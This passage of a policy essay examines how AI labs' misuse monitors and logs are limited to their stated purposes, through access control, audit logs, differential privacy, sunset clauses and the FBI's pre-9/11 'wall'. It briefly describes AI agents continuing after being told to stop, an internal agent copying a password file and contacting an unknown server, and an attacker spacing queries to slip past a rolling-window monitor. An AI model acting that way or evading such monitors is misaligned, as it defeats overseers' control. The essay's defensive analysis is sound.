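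2. Anthropic's automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic. They look for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials.
3. When they find something, they send a flag to the customer.
4. The customer's own staff read the conversations and decide what to do.

Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a company that turns on only the storage option hasn't ruled out review by Anthropic's staff.

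OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing (PSP), which differs mainly in the later steps:

1. The text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the text itself, encrypted with keys that its staff don't have.
2. Automated systems read related requests together. They look for people who probe the safeguards repeatedly or coordinate across accounts, and for AI agents that carry on after someone tells them to stop.
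3. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
4. OpenAI decides from that signal whether to take action against the customer, who can appeal and may choose to share the text in support.

The one exception is images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI must report and therefore keeps for its staff to review.

Under PSP, OpenAI can act against a customer whose text it can't read, so its staff may have to rely on a label they can't check. If PSP labelled a security firm's tests of its clients' defences "cyberattack, high severity", the firm might have to show OpenAI its clients' secrets to clear its name. EFS has the opposite weakness, because Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what happens if a customer ignores a flag. A criminal group posing as a software company would receive the warnings about itself. Anthropic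 reduces this risk by offering EFS only to organisations it has approved.

Both systems make casual reuse much harder. A product manager at the AI company can't browse conversations stored in a bank's cloud account, and a new executive can't change that by rewriting a policy. The systems may offer less protection against courts. The newsletter The Batch notes in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* that neither company has addressed whether someone suing it could obtain logs that its customers hold.

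Customers take on much of the work and expense. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that they must now find the staff to deal with alerts. They also pay their cloud provider for storing the data and for each time Anthropic's software reads it. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst cited in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), thinks PSP likewise moves the investigative work to the customer without reducing it. Anthropic has promised not to train classifiers on EFS conversations, so it also loses the chance to use the mistakes in them to improve its monitor.

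The risk of purpose stacking also moves to the customer. A bank that keeps a month of its employees' prompts for Anthropic's monitor could search them to find out who is looking for another job. Neither design prevents this, so employees have to rely on workplace and data-protection law.

Patient attackers are a problem for any monitor with a limited memory. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic doesn't disclose how long its rolling window is. Suppose the window is 30 days, and the attacker in the earlier example asks the eight suspicious questions one a week. The window never contains more than five of them, so the monitor puts the probability that the account belongs to an attacker at about 2% instead of 40%.

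EFS has been in public beta since late November. PSP was due to start rolling out in September, with a technical white paper. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report of 26 November, describes PSP as half of a privacy package for businesses, but it takes that description from OpenAI's product page and does not mention a white paper. Consumer ChatGPT accounts, including paid ones, are not eligible for PSP.

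### The software still has to read the text

The Batch makes the more basic objection to both designs that software can't scan a conversation without unlocking and reading it, wherever the conversation is stored. A company can truthfully say that its employees can't see the data, even though its programs read all of it. The company writes those programs, so it could change what they look for. Of the five parts of a monitor, EFS and PSP restrict storage and access but do much less to restrict analysis.

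Confidential computing could help. The processor decrypts data only inside an isolated area that the machine's owner can't look into. Before sending the decryption key, the customer's system asks the processor for an "attestation", a signed statement containing a digital fingerprint of the program inside. If someone changes the program to look for trade secrets as well as malware, the fingerprint changes, and the customer's system can withhold the key.

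In November, OpenAI began testing Private Inference, which uses confidential computing to run its models, with a small group of customers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that the company has given no date for general release. Private Inference is the other half of the package that includes PSP. It protects prompts and answers while the model is working, but this does not establish that the misuse scanner runs under the same protection.

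A fingerprint is useful only if someone knows what the program does. An outside auditor could inspect the code and publish the fingerprint of the approved version, but misuse classifiers change often because attackers change their methods. If the auditor has to approve each update, new attacks will get through while the company waits. If customers accept updates automatically, the fingerprint no longer limits what the company can run. In a conference talk, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads this work at OpenAI, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the open problems (Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*).

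Attackers can also compromise the hardware. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a cheap device attached to a server's memory to extract secrets from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the server, which most hackers lack but the data centre's operator has.

### Asking staff to state their purpose

An operator whose own staff need to see a log can make their access depend on why they want it. Byun, Bertino and Li proposed a standard design for this in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (2005). Each piece of data has a list of allowed purposes and a list of prohibited ones. Purposes form a tree, so a ban on "business" also covers "sales" and "product analytics" beneath it. Anyone who runs a search states a purpose, and the system checks whether their job lets them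 claim it and whether the data's lists permit it.

A lab could label the text of conversations as usable only for misuse detection, and their length and language as usable for analytics too. A product analyst could then look up the average length of a conversation, but a request for the text would fail.

Requiring employees to give a reason for each search stops honest mistakes and makes dishonest searches riskier, because a dishonest employee has to put a false reason on record. But the system can't verify the reason. Police officers who typed "investigation" into Flock's search form met the requirement without explaining anything. Empty answers would be harder to give if users had to choose from a menu of narrow purposes and enter a case number that the system could look up.

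### When is an action "for" a purpose?

To judge whether a stated reason is true, an auditor needs a definition of acting for a purpose. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) defines an action as being for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan optimised for that purpose, even if the action doesn't succeed. For example, a doctor who orders an X-ray to diagnose a patient is acting for the purpose of diagnosis even if the X-ray shows nothing.

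They model planning with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of choices under uncertainty. It specifies the situations a person can be in, the actions available, the probable results of each action, and a score for how well each result serves the purpose. The best plan has the highest expected score.

Suppose a reviewer receives a flag that has a 50% chance of being correct. The reviewer gains 10 points for deciding correctly whether to suspend the account and loses 1 point for the time each lookup takes.

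| Plan | Chance of deciding correctly | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Decide without reading anything | 50% | 5 |
| Read the flagged conversation, then decide | 90% | 8 |
| Read it, look up the user's employer, then decide | 90% | 7 |

The best plan for catching misuse is to read the conversation and decide. Looking up the employer isn't part of that plan, though it might be part of the best plan for finding sales leads. An auditor who sees the lookup in the access log can conclude that the reviewer was not acting only to catch misuse, provided the auditor is right about what the job requires.

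But suppose the reviewer opens the same conversation because it comes from a rival company, reads it, learns about the rival's next product and then correctly dismisses the flag. The log looks the same as an honest reviewer's. Because the same actions can fit two plans, the method can sometimes prove that someone broke the rule but never that they followed it. People also don't plan perfectly. A tired reviewer might check the employer out of habit, and the auditor would wrongly suspect a violation.

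An operator can partly solve this problem by giving staff fewer choices. If software assigns flags to reviewers at random, a reviewer who is curious about a rival can't pick out the rival's conversations, but may still misuse what turns up by chance.

### Access logs and divided access

A log of who opened what is useful only if the people in it can't edit it. In a hash chain, the system computes a short digital fingerprint, or hash, for each entry from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

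*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *entry*ₙ)

If a manager deletes entry 500, every fingerprint from that point on changes. The manager could recompute them all, so the operator has to regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside, who can later compare it with the log. Arranging the fingerprints in a tree lets an auditor check one entry among a million using about 20 fingerprints.

Browser makers use public logs of this kind to watch the companies that issue website security certificates. In September 2015, Google found from one of these logs that Symantec, a large issuer, had created a certificate for google.com without permission. The logs worked because Google had the means and a strong reason to check them. An access log at an AI lab also needs a reader with the means and a strong reason to check it. The log records only the searches that go through it, so an engineer who copies the underlying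 database may leave no entry.

Good evidence shows that acting on access logs changes behaviour. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022) studied employees at a large American academic hospital who had opened patient records without authorisation. About half received an email warning the same night, and 2% of them did it again, compared with 40% of the rest. A warning may do less to deter someone who stands to make money from the data.

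Another option is to divide the data. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* explains how the Chinese scheme for tracing AI agents does this. One government agency knows people's verified identities, and another knows which pseudonym belongs to which agent. Tracing an agent to its owner requires information from both agencies. The separation is organisational, so a state can defeat it by compelling both agencies, though doing so leaves a record in two places. A lab could likewise let its misuse team see conversations while a privacy office holds the account names. The team would lose some time on each real case, and a chief executive with authority over both offices could still order them to cooperate.

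### Statistics that hide individuals

Analysts who only want totals don't need access to the records at all. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, adds random noise to a statistic so that the result would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. Formally, for any two data sets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one person, and any set of results *S*:

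Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

Here *M* is the procedure that produces the statistic, and a smaller ε means more privacy. If ε is 0.5, one person's data can make any result at most about 1.65 times as likely. If the lab counts each user who asked about tax once, it could add noise that changes the total by 2 on average. This noise makes no practical difference to a count of 12,000 but, as intended, makes a count of 3 nearly meaningless.

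Each new statistic reveals a little more, and in the simplest accounting the values of ε add up. A lab that published 100 such counts from the same log would reach a total of 50, which guarantees almost no privacy. The lab therefore has to limit the total and decide which questions get a share of it. That limit gives the lab a reason to refuse marginal uses, and such reasons are rare in monitoring.

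Google researchers built a system of this kind to summarise chatbot conversations (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, *Urania*, 2025). It did better in privacy tests than a pipeline modelled on Anthropic's Clio. The method suits economic research and usage statistics, but it can't help catch an attacker because it works by hiding whether any particular person is in the data.

### Expiry dates, approvals and penalties

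Technical barriers only enforce a decision that somebody has made about what the monitor is for. A sunset clause makes that decision expire on a set date, so the monitor's supporters have to win a vote to keep it. Without the clause, the people who object to the monitor usually have to win a vote to stop it.

Expiry dates have had a long test in American surveillance law. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001, it set 16 of the new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent and extended the other two. The National Security Agency relied on one of those two, section 215, to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress renewed it several more times, although most of its members knew little about the programme until Edward Snowden disclosed it in 2013. In January 2014 an independent oversight board reported that it had found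 no case in which the records made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. With the next expiry date approaching, Congress ended the bulk collection in June 2015. Section 215 lapsed in March 2020.

Sunset clauses mostly led to renewal. The one that brought real change did so after legislators had learned from a leak and an independent report what they were voting on. An expiry date for a lab's misuse log would probably achieve little unless the people deciding whether to renew the log first see how much misuse it caught, who searched it and for what.

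Requiring fresh approval for each new use deals with changes between those dates. The operator has to ask before the new use starts, whereas under the GDPR's compatibility test it decides for itself whether the use fits the original purpose. This causes delay and tempts reviewers to approve everything. A committee that receives 200 requests a month will soon stop reading them, so it needs to approve routine uses as a class.

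Whoever approves a use of the monitor should not benefit from that use. Labs have begun to give outside reviewers access for related purposes. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, under protocols that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Reviewers who already test whether a monitor works could also sample the searches in its access log and ask what each was for, if the company added that to their task.

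Finally, the expected penalty for breaking the rules has to exceed the gain. Under the GDPR, fines for violating purpose limitation can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But if a barred use is worth €5 million to a company and regulators discover one such use in 50, the fine would have to exceed €250 million to make the use unprofitable on average. Biega and Finck count weak enforcement and a lack of concrete guidance for practitioners among the main obstacles to purpose limitation. Penalties for individuals can work differently, because an analyst who risks prison gains little from the company's profit. Singapore's law on contact-tracing data, for example, allows up to two years in prison for misuse.

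### One entry in a purpose register

A purpose register puts these decisions in one document that outsiders can check. Each monitor gets an entry, and any use the entry doesn't permit needs new approval. The GDPR already requires most companies to keep records of how they process personal data, including the purposes and, where possible, time limits for deletion. It doesn't require them to list prohibited uses, measure success or set an expiry date for the purpose itself, and it doesn't cover logs without personal data.

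An entry for the misuse log of an invented lab might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Stated aim | Find accounts that seek help with malware, fraud, or biological or chemical weapons |
| Data | Prompts, outputs and classifier scores, deleted after 30 days; for confirmed misuse, after one year |
| Permitted uses | Reviewing flags; suspending accounts; correcting the misuse classifier; differentially private counts of flags |
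| Barred uses | Training general models; sales; assessing staff; finding the source of leaks |
| Exceptions | Valid legal orders; an imminent threat to life, with a report to the reviewer within 24 hours |
| Reviewer | An outside auditor, who receives the access log directly and samples 200 searches every quarter |
| Success measure | Catches at least 70% of 1,000 planted attempts a quarter; at least one flag in five is correct |
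| Expiry | 31 December 2027, unless the board renews it after reading the auditor's report |

This entry gives the auditor something definite to test. If a security manager searches the log for a phrase from a newspaper article, that is a barred use, whatever the manager thinks "safety" means. If the catch rate falls to 20% while requests for statistics grow, the board will see that the log no longer serves the purpose users accepted.

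The figures in the entry are debatable. A 70% target might lead staff to plant easy attempts, so the auditor should write some of the attempts. If one flag in five is correct, reviewers read four innocent people's conversations for every guilty person's. A lab that looks for rarer and more dangerous misuse may have to accept a much worse ratio.

A register can't restrain a lab that ignores or quietly edits it, so the auditor should keep a dated copy of every version. Publishing the entry would let customers hold the lab to it as well.

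### The wall between intelligence and criminal investigations

The strongest objection to keeping purposes strictly separate is that someone may need to combine the information gathered for each. The best-known example is the "wall" inside American law enforcement before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) created a special court that could approve wiretaps of suspected spies and terrorists. Unlike criminal wiretaps, these didn't require evidence of an ordinary crime, but a senior official had to certify that "the purpose" of the surveillance was to obtain foreign intelligence. Courts and the Justice Department read "the purpose" to mean the primary purpose. They worried that prosecutors would otherwise use intelligence wiretaps to avoid the stricter criminal rules, and the same worry led to Germany's re-collection test.

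In July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures that allowed FBI intelligence agents and criminal prosecutors to share information under certain conditions. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that people misunderstood and misapplied the procedures almost immediately. They covered only contact with prosecutors, but barriers also grew up between FBI agents, even on the same squad. Agents also came to believe that they couldn't share intelligence unrelated to FISA.

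FBI agents had reason to be careful about sharing information. In September 2000 the government admitted errors in about 75 FISA applications, many of which had misdescribed how it kept intelligence and criminal investigations apart. The FISA court barred one agent from appearing before it. Agents could therefore get into serious trouble for sharing too much but were unlikely to be punished for sharing too little.

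In late August 2001 an FBI analyst learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, was in the United States. The analyst asked the New York office to open an intelligence investigation. A criminal investigator there, working on the 2000 bombing of the warship USS Cole, wanted to join the search, but the analyst said the wall prevented it. The investigator wrote back angrily that "someday someone will die". The office assigned the search to one intelligence agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. On 11 September, Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, whom the FBI was also looking for, helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

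The Commission concluded that the analyst had misread the rules, and that the criminal investigator could lawfully have searched for Mihdhar as part of the Cole case. It thought that more resources, a different approach and luck might have allowed the FBI to find both men. The wall was only one cause. The CIA had known since early 2000 that Mihdhar had an American visa, and failed to make sure that the FBI knew.

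In October 2001 the Patriot Act changed "the purpose" to "a significant purpose". This legalized purpose stacking, because prosecution could now be the main aim of an intelligence wiretap as long as gathering intelligence was a significant one. The FISA court tried to keep part of the wall, but a special appeals court overruled it in November 2002. Congress made the new wording permanent in 2006, along with 13 other provisions.

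Removing the wall had its own risks. After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, secretly searched his home under FISA and held him for two weeks. The government apologised and paid $2 million. In 2007 a federal judge ruled that the "significant purpose" wording was unconstitutional because it let the government avoid the normal requirements for criminal searches. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2009 because Mayfield no longer had standing, and did not decide whether the wording was constitutional.

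### What a wall would cost an AI lab

An AI lab's security and alignment teams often need the same logs. For example, an internal agent might copy a password file and then connect to an unfamiliar server. The security team would consider whether a hacker is using an employee's account, and the alignment team, which studies whether models do what people want, would consider whether the model is acting on its own. The network records might support one explanation and the agent's written reasoning the other.

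If each team can see only its own records, the lab may be slow to recognize a serious incident. Suppose one such event in 1,000 is serious, and each of two teams has a piece of evidence that is 30 times as likely in a serious event as in a harmless one. Either piece alone raises the probability of a serious incident to about 3%, which most teams would put in a queue. If the pieces are independent, together they raise it to about 47%, and somebody should stop the agent at once. A formal request between the teams might take a day, during which an agent can run thousands of commands.

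The lab's staff would probably also share less than the rules allow, as FBI agents did. An engineer who isn't sure whether a transcript contains protected staff data will often not forward it. A rule that people can apply in a few seconds, and a named person who can answer questions at any hour, would reduce this overcaution. So would treating a failure to share a warning as seriously as an improper search.

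But the wall's failure is an argument for sharing between teams with closely related aims. It is a much weaker argument for uses unrelated to stopping a dangerous event. Catching a stolen password doesn't require ranking engineers by speed from an agent log. The lab can let both teams read the log and still bar managers, sales staff and leak investigators from it. Separately, the lab has a reason to keep a monitor's results out of training, because training on them could ruin the monitor as a measure of the model's behaviour.

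Another option is to restrict how the lab uses the information while leaving access fairly open. American aviation regulators accept such limits on the use of safety data, with exceptions that pilots know in advance. A lab could let its security and alignment teams share everything about an incident but commit not to discipline employees over what the teams find, except for theft, sabotage or deliberately disabling a safeguard. Some employees would escape punishment for carelessness, and the lab might have to keep someone it would rather dismiss. But the engineer who gave the agent its task would have much less reason to hide what they had asked it to do.
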